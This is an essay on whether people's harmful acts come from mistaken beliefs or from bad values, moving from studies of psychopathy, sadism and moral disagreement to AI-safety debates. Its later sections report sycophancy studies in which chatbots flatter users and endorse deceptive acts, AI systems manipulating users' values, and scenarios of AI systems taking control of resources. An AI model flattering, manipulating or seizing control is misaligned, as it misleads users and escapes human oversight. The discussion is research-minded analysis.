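It matters more whether psychopaths know how their victims feel. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits affected people's judgments about frightening others much more than about physically hurting them. Someone who hardly ever feels fear may underestimate how bad it is, just as the misinformed official underestimated the flood. Harma Meffert and colleagues found in 2013 that psychopathic offenders had weaker brain responses than other men to films of hands being hurt or caressed.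 But the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt. If they can empathise when asked, their usual indifference isn't just an inability to understand.

Some of psychopaths' behaviour may have more to do with execution or willpower. *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* examines the theory that psychopaths have trouble adjusting their behaviour once they are set on a response. Across 94 samples with 7,340 participants, the link between psychopathy and this difficulty was small to medium. This difficulty could help explain why a robber doesn't stop when things go wrong, but it is a poor explanation of a two-year fraud.

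Psychopathy is therefore fairly good evidence that some people would still do harm after correction. It doesn't show that many would, since surveys suggest that well under 2 per cent of adults meet the usual criteria. But a few can do great damage if they have enough followers, and Althaus and his colleagues think that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong psychopathic, narcissistic or similar traits.

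### Paying to hurt someone

A person who doesn't care about others will hurt them only when there is something to gain. A cruel person wants others to suffer, and we can test for this by seeing whether people will pay to cause harm that brings them no other benefit.

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let players give up some of their own winnings to destroy other players' winnings, and most of them did. The players knew what they were destroying and what it cost. But some players had received more money than others without earning it, and many of those who destroyed it seem to have thought it undeserved. Their motive may have been spite, or a dislike of unfairness that they would pay to act on.

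In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus tested whether some people enjoy causing suffering. They offered participants a choice of unpleasant jobs, including cleaning toilets, putting a hand in ice water and dropping live bugs into a grinder. Just over a quarter chose to kill the bugs, and people who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to do so. (The grinder had a hidden barrier, so no bugs died.) In a second study, participants could blast noise at an opponent who never retaliated. When they had to earn the chance by doing a boring task, only the more sadistic participants were willing to do it.

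The participants may have guessed that there was no opponent, and a burst of noise is much milder than torture. But later research by David Chester and colleagues, published in 2019, makes ignorance of the harm a less likely explanation. In eight studies with 2,255 participants, sadistic people enjoyed aggression only to the extent that they thought the other person was suffering. If these participants had believed the victim was unharmed, correcting that belief would have made them enjoy the aggression more.

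Chester and his colleagues also found that sadistic people felt worse afterwards. This looks like the regret that Aristotle took as a sign of having acted in ignorance or from weakness, and perhaps some sadistic people would stop if they could foresee it. But a person who gives up cruelty only because it worsens their own mood has corrected a mistake about their feelings, and still doesn't care about the victim.

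Brain imaging adds little to the evidence that some people enjoy others' suffering. Neuroscience News describes a study in which brain activity in highly psychopathic people suggested that they might enjoy imagining others in pain. But the same brain areas are active in many other situations, so this is weaker evidence of enjoyment than if the participants had given something up for the experience.

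Most people's values are quite different. In 2014, Molly Crockett and colleagues asked volunteers how much money they would give up to reduce the number of electric shocks given to them or to an anonymous stranger. On average, they gave up about twice as much to spare the stranger as to spare themselves. The volunteers had felt the shocks themselves and knew what they were choosing. If cruelty were the only value that survived correction, the strong claim would be close to the truth.

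### Strangers who need help

Indifference is much more common than cruelty. About a quarter of the dictators in Dana's original game took an extra dollar when they could see that it cost the other person four. Christoph Engel's 2011 review covered more than a hundred papers on simpler dictator games, in which one person divides a sum of money with another. Dictators gave away 28 per cent on average, and 36 per cent of them gave nothing. They could hardly have been mistaken about anything in such a simple game. But the stakes are usually small, and the recipient may not need the money any more than the dictator does, so keeping it isn't very harmful.

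The stakes are higher outside the laboratory. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that the best malaria charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. Suppose a parent would spend $500,000 to save their own child but won't spend $5,000 to save a stranger's. If they believe the estimate, they are treating the stranger's child as worth less than

5,000 / 500,000 = 1 per cent

as much as their own. The official who flooded a town counted the residents at 20 per cent.

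Most people have never heard of the estimate, and those who have may doubt it, so their failure to give could come from a factual error. It could also come from the familiar error of responding to one vivid victim and ignoring thousands of others. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tried to correct that second error in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). They paid people $5 to complete a survey, then asked them to donate to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia gave $2.83 on average, while people who read statistics about millions of victims gave $1.17. Other participants, who first learned about this inconsistency, gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims.

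The lesson removed most of the inconsistency by making people less generous to Rokia, so anyone who expects better reasoning to make people kinder needs evidence for it. The result doesn't prove that the lower amount reflects what people really valued, because thinking analytically may dampen sympathy that they would endorse on reflection.

Knowing which charity does the most good doesn't always lead people to choose it, either. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism* (2018), Jonathan Berman and colleagues made charities' effectiveness easy to compare, but people still often chose a less effective one because they preferred its cause. They gave much more attention to the same kind of information when choosing investments, so they could evidently understand it.

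Whether this belongs in the residue depends on how much partiality is acceptable, which more information about malaria won't settle. Few people would blame a father for saving his own daughter before a stranger, and many would think less of him if he tossed a coin. But it is hard to find a principle that permits him to let strangers die so that he can buy a slightly better car. Someone who thinks he does nothing wrong by buying it will say his values are fine and the strong claim survives, while someone who thinks strangers should count for much more will conclude that most well-informed people have faulty values.

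### Honour, birds and fundamental disagreement

If people can agree on all the facts, reason equally well and still disagree about what is right, correction won't give everyone the same values. In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argue that some moral disagreements are probably of this kind. Their main example is the "culture of honour" that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen described among white men in the American South. In this culture, a man is supposed to answer an insult, with violence if necessary.

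In one experiment, Cohen and his colleagues had an accomplice bump into male students in a corridor at the University of Michigan and call them an "asshole". Cortisol rose by 79 per cent in southerners who were insulted and 42 per cent in those who were not. In northerners, it rose by 33 per cent after an insult and 39 per cent without one. In another experiment, employers around the country received a letter from a job applicant with a criminal past. In some letters he admitted to killing a man who had boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight, and in others to stealing cars. Southern employers responded to the killer more sympathetically than northern ones did, but there was no such difference for the thief.

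Doris and Plakias see no good evidence that the two groups disagree about a non-moral fact, have different interests at stake or are reasoning badly. Nisbett and Cohen traced the culture of honour to herding, where a reputation for violence could stop people from stealing a man's animals. If a student in Michigan with no animals to protect still thinks that an insult calls for violence, his attitude resembles the ideas of purity that Alexander thinks outlived the danger of syphilis.

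In *The Argument from Disagreement and the Role of Cross-Cultural Empirical Data* (2010), Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser doubt that this evidence can settle the matter. A rise in cortisol isn't a moral judgment, and an employer may sympathise with a killer without thinking he did right. Southerners may also have a different belief about what an insult means. If they think it means that the other man is about to attack, or that he will tell everyone they are cowards, the two groups aren't judging the same act, which is Duncker's point about usury.

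Fraser and Hauser suggest a different example. Western participants usually think that causing harm by acting is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act, but a study found that people in a rural Mayan population didn't draw this distinction. The two groups seem to disagree about morality itself, unless the Western tendency is a reasoning error, as Gawronski and Ng's term for it, "omission bias", implies.

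Richard Brandt had looked for a clearer case among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children tied up birds and played with them so roughly that the birds usually died, and adults didn't seem to mind. Brandt asked whether the Hopi thought that birds felt no pain, or that the birds would be rewarded after death. He found no such belief, and tentatively concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had different basic attitudes to animal suffering. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that an outsider can't easily tell whether two cultures understand an act in the same way. Her warning is reasonable, but it applies equally to claims that cultures share their basic values. A more familiar example is that many people who have watched films of factory farms still eat the meat.

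Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, describe disagreements that persist under seemingly ideal conditions, where well-intentioned people have plenty of time and want to agree. Their examples include abortion and pandemic lockdowns. But these conditions fall far short of the correction test, because well-intentioned people can still have false beliefs. The paper observes that people in such disputes disagree about which sources to trust, and that some facts, such as how a policy will affect future generations, may be impossible to settle.

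None of these cases is conclusive, because a critic can always suggest another hidden difference in belief. But each difference the critic assumes without evidence weakens the case for preferring that explanation to a difference in values. Althaus expects differences in values to become more prominent if technology makes people rich enough to stop arguing about how to create jobs or lower prices.

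### Would full understanding change the wish?

A supporter of the strong claim can accept all this evidence and still say that none of these people really understood what they were doing. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says that a tyrant who kills or banishes whomever he likes does what seems best to him but not what he wants, because he wants what is good and is mistaken about what that is. On this view, the sadist and the theocrat make the same kind of mistake as the man reaching for a bad fruit.

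Michael Smith gave a modern version of this reply in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argues that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, meaning that we had all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires that we could justify. He thinks that when people argue about right and wrong, they assume that all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, there would be no moral facts. Smith finds some encouragement in the history of slavery, which people once disagreed about fiercely and almost all now condemn.

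Smith's critics ask why coherence should make a cruel person kind. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer, knows exactly how it feels to them, and plans accordingly. In later work, Smith replied that any rational agent needs its capacity to think and act, and must therefore want to protect that capacity in others as well as itself. The step from itself to others is difficult because Caligula can want nobody to interfere with his thinking while he interferes with everyone else's, much like Ozy's sincere Nazi.

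The reply also risks being true by definition. If nobody counts as fully understanding suffering unless they want to stop it, then everyone who fully understands it will want to stop it, but we learn nothing new about torturers. The strong claim is worth testing only if we describe understanding without mentioning what the person goes on to want. A torturer who can accurately predict what his victim will feel, say and remember would meet such a description, and skilled torturers can probably do this.

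Past agreement is weaker evidence than Smith suggests. People learned a lot about one another during the centuries in which they turned against slavery, but armies and navies also ended it by force, and later generations grew up where defending it was shameful. A commenter on the fanaticism essay similarly argues that Western traditions of philosophical argument spread largely through conquest, or because countries imitated the West to avoid being conquered. Wei Dai thinks that getting everyone to agree through reflection would require a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect about values, and that the breakthrough would have to be convincing enough for everyone to accept. He adds that people use moral views partly to compete for status and are reluctant to admit it.

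Better evidence would come from people who start with opposed values and have no social reason to agree. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking to an AI model about a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Researchers could hold similar conversations with people who want to create hell or who think a hated group deserves to suffer, correcting only their factual beliefs and then asking privately what they still want. They would need to vary the order of the facts, use guides with different moral views, and give participants something to lose by their answers. If nearly everyone gave up the harmful wish under all these conditions, Socrates would have a much stronger case. If they learned the facts and still accepted a loss to see their enemies suffer, it would be hard to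 keep calling the wish a mistake.

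## Which human safety problems are failures of values

Sadists, fanatics and people who ignore distant strangers already do harm. Wei Dai worries that powerful AI could lead ordinary people to do so too, by putting them in situations that human judgment has never had to handle. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), he compares people with machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. These systems also fail on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has found or designed to fool them. Researchers can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon by changing the photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Most of the dangers he lists could come from AI systems that work as intended.

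### Power, novelty and temptation

AI might give people so much power, or change their circumstances so quickly, that their moral development can't keep up. Power and novelty cause different problems. Power often exposes a fault that was already there. The official who counts the residents' losses at 60 per cent evacuates when the probability of a flood is above about 0.17, whereas someone who gave those losses full weight would evacuate above 0.1. With one town, the fault may never affect a decision. But if the same official is in charge of 1,000 towns whose flood probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, about 130 towns fall between the two thresholds, and the official wrongly leaves their residents at home. Correcting the official's beliefs, reasoning or willpower would not change these decisions, so they belong in the residue.

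Powerful people may also get so excited about a new technology that they build it without thinking seriously about the consequences. That is a reasoning error, and the correction test would not count it as a failure of values, provided they would mind the consequences once they saw them.

Problems caused by new situations are harder to classify. Suppose someone can make a million copies of their own mind and has to decide whether deleting half of them would be murder. They may know exactly how the copying works and still have no settled attitude to it, because they have never needed one. Like Joe in the cafeteria, they could give either answer without making a mistake, so the correction test has no single result. It seems wrong to call this a bad value, since they haven't yet formed a value on the question. But they could still do something terrible and irreversible before they form one,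 so the obvious precaution is to wait.

Dai also expects AI to offer people things that part of their motivation can't resist, such as far more addictive video games and social media. Here the fault is weakness of will, and the correction test removes the harm almost by definition, because it imagines the person with a firm will. In practice, nobody could resist every temptation that a capable system could devise. People would have to limit their access in advance, as participants in the phone experiment did when they set limits for the next day.

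An extreme case is a society in which everyone is permanently on pleasant drugs with no side effects. Its members would probably never check whether this was what they wanted. They wouldn't regret it either, so we couldn't rely on regret to reveal a mistake. It is often unclear why we should favor a person's earlier wish over a later one, but here we have a fairly good reason to, because the drugged state takes away the ability to reconsider.

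### Searching for what people like

An AI system that searches for what people most want might find the cases where their judgment fails. Suppose a person rates plans accurately, never above 10, except that one plan in 100,000 is worthless but they would rate it 50. If they compare 20 plans, they have a 1 in 5,000 chance of meeting one of these. If an AI system searches a million plans for the ones they would rate highest, it will find about ten, and all ten will be at the top of its list, so the person's rare errors will decide the result even though their judgment is no worse than before.

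Whether the correction test would remove the harm depends on why the plan gets a 50. The people who gave a robot hand good ratings when it was only in front of the ball had a false belief about what they were seeing, and would have withdrawn their ratings if they had seen it from the side. Dai suggests that many ineffective charities work similarly, by appealing to whatever part of the brain judges how much good we are doing. A donor who wanted to help would presumably stop giving after finding out that the charity achieved nothing.

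But a person might see a plan accurately and still rate it too highly by some other standard of their own. One commenter on Dai's work points out that people want some things beforehand, enjoy others at the time and approve of others afterwards. For example, someone might try a video game for its graphics, keep playing for the gameplay and later want to talk about the story. A search for whatever people want most could find something they neither enjoy nor approve of. It isn't clear whether wanting, enjoying and approving should all count, or by how much. Dai thinks philosophy may eventually answer this, and wants to find out before anyone makes irreversible choices based on what people think their values are.

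### Bad arguments and deliberate manipulation

People will also ask AI systems for moral advice, and may get arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. For example, a man might ask whether he has to keep visiting his difficult mother in her care home. The AI argues that children owe their parents nothing because they never agreed to be born, and he stops going. If the argument contains a false premise or an invalid step, he has made a reasoning error, and he might start visiting again if someone showed him the flaw the next day.

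Ten years later, he may no longer care about her. Like the traditionalist whose idea of purity has outlasted the danger of syphilis, he could accept that the argument was bad and still not visit. The result of the correction test therefore depends on which of his values we hold fixed. His neglect is an error that correction would remove if we use the values he had before he heard the argument, but it is part of the residue if we use the values he has now.

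Deliberate manipulation raises the same difficulty. Dai expects people to use AI systems to change others' values for personal gain, and he thinks attackers would have the advantage. An attacking system can learn by trial and error, because it can easily check whether the target has started to do what the attacker wants. A defending system has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how anyone could specify the difference. The target could avoid manipulation by cutting off all outside contact, even with other people, who might be repeating what an AI told them, but would then have nobody to learn from.

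The contest also favours people who are certain of their values. Someone who cares only about the glory of their god can have an AI block every message that might change their mind, but someone who is unsure what matters and wants to keep learning has to let some of those messages through. Dai admits that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him, which suggests that well-meaning people could easily start manipulating others too.

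The truth may undo the damage when a manipulator relies on lies, but if months of flattery and fear have changed what the target cares about, there may be no false belief left to correct. We can't condemn every change that someone else brings about, because friends and novels also change people's values, often for the better. A reasonable test is to tell the person how the influence worked and see whether they still accept its result, much as Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would tell the official about the photograph. This test may miss skilled manipulation, because a skilled manipulator would try to make sure that the person still accepted the result.

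Rohin Shah, who later led the experiments with simulated people on grids, doubted that manipulation needed separate attention. He saw it as one of many bad things that competing AI systems could do to each other's users, and preferred to avoid such competition altogether. Dai replied that the systems might prevent most of the other harms by cooperating, perhaps even by merging, but that the terms would reflect each system's power beforehand and so might favour systems with simple values. In *Alignment Newsletter 38*, Shah (2018) found this plausible but wasn't confident either way.

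### Whether values can misfire

A commenter called cyberbyte asked Dai what it could mean for a person's values to fail. An image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon is wrong because the picture shows a panda. But we judge outcomes for a person by that person's values, so it is unclear what could make the values themselves wrong. They might be inconsistent or change over time, but cyberbyte considered those different problems.

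Dai answered that our values probably make sense only in a small region of all possible situations and are more or less random elsewhere. He didn't think it seemed right to treat those random answers as what someone really wants. Cyberbyte objected that everything we value for its own sake is arbitrary in a sense, since if we could give a further reason for it, we would value it only as a means. Cyberbyte also argued that someone facing two completely alien situations would be indifferent between them rather than rank them at random. If the person later came to prefer one, they would have learned something about it without their values changing. For example, Cyberbyte wasn't sure whether a government should spend more on education or on healthcare, but attributed this to not knowing what the money would achieve.

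Dai replied that some values still seem less arbitrary than others. We learn some as children in familiar situations and can defend others with philosophical arguments, but a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain has neither kind of support. He also revised his account of what goes wrong, suggesting that our values apply to simplified mental models of the world, not directly to the world. When a situation is too alien for us to model, our values have nothing to apply to.

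Cyberbyte's point about arbitrariness still holds. If the cosmic ray left someone with a lasting love of lighthouses, they value lighthouses, however strange the cause. But we can reasonably ask whether an answer expresses any lasting attitude. If a person prefers one alien future on Monday and the other on Tuesday, or changes their answer when we swap the order of the questions, we have little reason to build either future for them.

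The prediction that people will be indifferent is less convincing, because people who have no settled view often give a definite answer anyway, and irrelevant details influence it. For example, the students who offered more for wine because of their social security numbers didn't say they were indifferent. An AI system that took such answers literally could act on them with great confidence.

Dai concedes a lot to cyberbyte in the reply about mental models. If the mental model is wrong, the failure is closer to a false belief than to a bad value, and a good enough explanation might fix it. But more knowledge won't always be enough. The government could know exactly how many children would learn to read and how many patients would live, and still have no settled view about how to compare the two. Some situations may be too complicated for a human mind to model accurately. To apply the correction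 test, we would then have to work out what someone would choose if they understood something that they can't understand without becoming a very different person.

Cyberbyte also asked why an aligned AI wouldn't avoid corrupting people, given that they would object to being corrupted. Dai said that many people haven't thought about the problem or don't care about it, and that an AI aligned with them might not care either. He said this indifference was probably an error that an AI could help them correct. Even an AI that tried to avoid corrupting its user might not know how to ask for guidance without influencing the answer, and if it were too cautious, it could hardly act at all.

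Another commenter argued that the problem is hopeless if we can never recognise the situations in which our values misfire, and that we are already immune if we can. But people often recognise a mistake too late, or recognise other people's mistakes more easily than their own. A former cult member might recognise their mistake at forty, after signing away their house at twenty-five.

### Whether explicit reasoning protects people

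A commenter, identifiable as Shah from his remarks about his newsletter and a recent interview, thought Dai's comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick, intuitive judgments to be badly wrong in unfamiliar environments. But he argued that people can also reason explicitly and recognize when a situation is beyond their understanding, so they should be able to notice that something is trying to fool them.

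Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that we feel confused when they disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or we can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He described persuasive but wrong arguments as adversarial examples for explicit reasoning, and suggested that people had exploited such weaknesses in Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults. A far more capable persuader would probably exploit them more effectively. Given plenty of time and friendly company, people might eventually reach the right answer through explicit reasoning, but perhaps only the small minority who are especially good at it.

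Shah agreed on balance, though he noted that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very different from the one they evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they were trained on. He also mentioned a finding that supports Dai. Inputs that fool one neural network tend to fool others with different designs, so combining several networks gives little protection. An argument that fools one careful person might likewise fool a committee of careful people.

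Shah's evidence is strongest for questions where mistakes become obvious. Engineers can use explicit reasoning to design a bridge unlike any before it, partly because bad bridges fall down. A bad moral argument may never produce an equally obvious failure, and people who have accepted it may see its results as a success. Explicit reasoning therefore protects people better against factual errors than against errors about what to value, so Dai's worry about persuasive moral arguments still largely applies. The exchange doesn't establish how small the region is in which people judge well. Dai said the comparison had led him to expect bad behaviour almost everywhere outside a small region, instead of in a few rare cases, but an analogy can't measure the region's size.

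### Bob and the distant future

Researchers often sort possible AI disasters into misuse, where the people involved wanted the bad outcome; misalignment, where the AI wanted it but its makers didn't; and accident, where nobody in power wanted it but someone made an error. Katja Grace argues in *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) that these categories are less helpful for thinking about particular scenarios.

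Her example is Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it, and he will struggle if he doesn't. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses use petrol vehicles even when their owners expect climate change to be catastrophic. Eventually the AI systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping many twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful.

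This looks like misuse, because Bob knowingly preferred a good business to a long human future. It also looks like misalignment, because the universe ends up serving the AI systems' strange goals. And it may have been an accident by the legislators and manufacturers who left the decision to Bob. Grace says that the outcome needed both Bob's values and the AI's, so we can't attribute it to either alone. She considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

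The correction test would leave Bob's choice as it is if he already knows what he is doing and doesn't care. But it matters how much difference he makes. Suppose his purchase raises the chance of losing a future with 10 billion people in it by one in a billion. The expected loss is then

10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10 lives,

and we would think badly of anyone who knowingly traded ten lives for a better business. If the systems will take over whatever Bob does, though, refusing to buy would ruin him and save nobody. A fully informed Bob who cared a great deal about the future might buy one too. Everyone could pass the correction test individually, and together they would still destroy something that all of them valued.

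We could test whether Bob's values are at fault by asking whether he would vote for a law that stopped him and all his competitors from using these systems. If he would, his values may be fine, and the problem is that people lack a way to act together. If he would vote against it because he considers the future someone else's problem, he resembles the official who discounts the residents, except that the people he discounts haven't been born and can't object.

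### What reclassifying a fault changes

A disaster caused by a factual error may not reflect badly on someone's character, but it is no less harmful. Suppose the misinformed official and the discounting official each have an AI system that runs the town's sirens and buses and does exactly as it is told. Both officials tell it to do nothing, and both towns flood. Using an obedient system in place of a human deputy may even remove a safeguard, because the deputy might have seen the water rising and objected.

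AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility protects people from a system with bad goals, but it makes safety depend on the judgment of whoever is in charge. Dai therefore thinks that corrigibility can in some ways work against safety. Another researcher replied that a system could defer to an idealised human, perhaps one reflecting somewhere safe and comfortable, instead of the real one. This would in effect build the correction test into the machine. Shah was wary of the idea because he would often trust real people who have to live with the consequences more than idealised people who reason about them from afar. The machine would also need to work out what the idealised person would say, and it can't infer this from behaviour without assumptions about human error.

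Reclassifying a failure changes the remedy. An AI system could correct the misinformed official's figure, remind the procrastinator at eight o'clock and ask the careless official to check the address. All three would welcome the help because it serves aims they already have. The discounting official would gain nothing from such help. To protect that town, someone would have to change the official's values, overrule the official or give the job to somebody else. Unlike providing a weather forecast, each of these involves a conflict over power.

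Someone who wants to do harm will also welcome good advice, and a poisoner who understands the chemistry is more dangerous than one who doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that 990 of 1,000 powerful people mean well but each do 1 unit of harm a year by mistake, while the other 10 mean harm and each do 10 units. Mistakes cause 990 of the 1,090 units, so a supporter of the strong claim could attribute about 91 per cent of the harm to error.

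Suppose everyone now gets an AI adviser that prevents nine in ten mistakes. The well-meaning people then do 99 units of harm. If the adviser also makes the other ten people three times as effective, they do 300, so the total falls to 399, but three-quarters of it is now deliberate. If it makes them twelve times as effective, they do 1,200 and the total rises to 1,299. Harmful values can therefore be a minor cause of harm today and the main cause once AI has corrected most errors. An adviser could refuse to help the ten only if it could recognise them.

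### Whether AI advice corrects errors

All of this assumes that AI systems correct people's mistakes, which they can do. The AI conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories worked mainly through facts and arguments. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the participant's belief, and people who ask a chatbot for advice usually don't tell it to do that.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who got sycophantic answers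 became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. These participants also rated the answers as better and trusted the model more.

The participants still cared about their friends, but they had become surer of a flattering account of what had happened, and people are least likely to ask anyone to correct that kind of error. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, helps explain how this works in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Their views changed mainly because the chatbot selected facts one-sidedly, whereas they enjoyed the conversations mainly because it agreed with them. Participants preferred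 the sycophantic chatbots and thought them unbiased, so they wouldn't have known they needed a second opinion.

Companies can make this worse by training their models on users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that one likely cause was extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Serious cases seem to be a small share of ordinary use. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality, lead the user to value judgments that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their values. These categories roughly match faults in beliefs, values and actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but at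 that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of them daily. They were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters, and users rated the flagged conversations higher than others. The researchers judged the potential for harm from the text alone, so we don't know how many people went on to do something they regretted.

The persuasive skill that helps an AI correct false beliefs can also help it create them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, and the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This supports Dai's fear of persuasive wrong arguments, although the models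 made political claims that someone could check, while he worries most about philosophical arguments.

Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones may flatter people less. But the studies suggest that AI advice is best at correcting errors that people want corrected, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, and is more likely to reinforce errors they are attached to.

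### Dai's later doubts and some more hopeful replies

Dai has since become more pessimistic about people. He argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) that humans can't safely build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the model for its values, and he lists eight flaws that he thinks would be hard to fix even with AI's help. People have no workable moral theory. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and don't understand the nature of philosophy well enough to improve at it. They are easy to manipulate. Much of their morality is a competition for status, and many of them want power and rank, which they can gain only at someone else's expense. People also underestimate how flawed they are, so they put too much faith in partial solutions.

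Of the problems on Dai's list, only the desire for power and rank is clearly a fault in values, though competition for status is partly one. The rest are mostly errors of belief and reasoning, or gaps where people have no settled values. Someone could therefore accept both the strong claim and nearly all of Dai's list, and still conclude that humans are unfit to supervise a superintelligence.

The desire for rank is an example of a value that better information and self-control can't satisfy for everyone. If ten people each want above all to be the most powerful person in the world, perfect information and self-control will still leave nine of them disappointed and probably more dangerous.

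One reader replied that Dai had mixed together several kinds of problem. The reader thinks moral theories fail because they are rough summaries of rules that helped groups survive, so there may be no correct theory that people have missed. The reader also thinks the desire for status may be useful, since many people would do nothing without it. They also disputed one of Dai's examples of overconfidence, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose leaders said they were trying to do as much good as possible. Dai thinks these leaders overestimated their competence at philosophy and strategy, while the reader blames fraud and bad incentives. Dai and the reader therefore disagree about whether the collapse of FTX was a failure of belief or of values.

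Dai's own experience gives some support to the view that status can be useful, since competing for it can encourage careful thought if the right people gain it. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he describes the online community where he has spent most of his adult life as one in which people gain status by pointing out where others haven't been careful or sceptical enough.

Dai is more doubtful about everyone else. Forethought, a research organisation, published an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill about "viatopia", a state of society from which people could reach a very good future without agreeing now on what it would be. Proposals for getting there include helping people reflect on their values and organising public debate so that better arguments win. Dai objected that people disagree about which arguments are better, and that the vast majority lack both the mental capacity and a good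 enough philosophical tradition to reflect on their values in a positive way. He offered no measurement of this. The responses of people who reconsidered their answers to Allais's problem suggest that many can reflect on a choice when someone shows them a conflict in it, but that reflection needn't bring their views closer together.

MacAskill is more optimistic about what AI could contribute. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he suggested that developers could train AI systems to help users reflect on their values and consider how their choices affect others, without promoting a particular moral view. Such a system might ask the man with the difficult mother how he would feel about his decision in ten years, instead of giving him an argument for staying at home. In his 2018 response to Dai, Shah hoped that we could train the people who supervise AI not to have these problems.

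Dai doubts that AI will be good at this by default. Developers train models most easily where there is a lot of data or a quick way to check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and philosophy has neither. He has recently put more hope in making AI better at strategy. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) suggests that an AI good enough at strategy might realise that it was too dangerous for AI systems to keep improving themselves, and help people arrange a pause. Dai accepts that this could backfire, because a misaligned AI with better strategy would find it easier to take over.

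One commenter hoped that a reasonably intelligent and impartial AI could find cooperative strategies nobody had thought of and recommend them to everyone. Another replied that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but lack the power to coordinate the world. If so, they are like the Bob who would vote for the law, and giving each of them better advice separately won't be enough.

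Advisers may not be impartial, either. Another participant in these discussions argued that people should leave philosophical thinking to AI, because Claude already reasons better about philosophy and starts from better values than the American president, Elon Musk or the general public. Dai asked what answers Grok, the model made by Musk's company, would give Musk.
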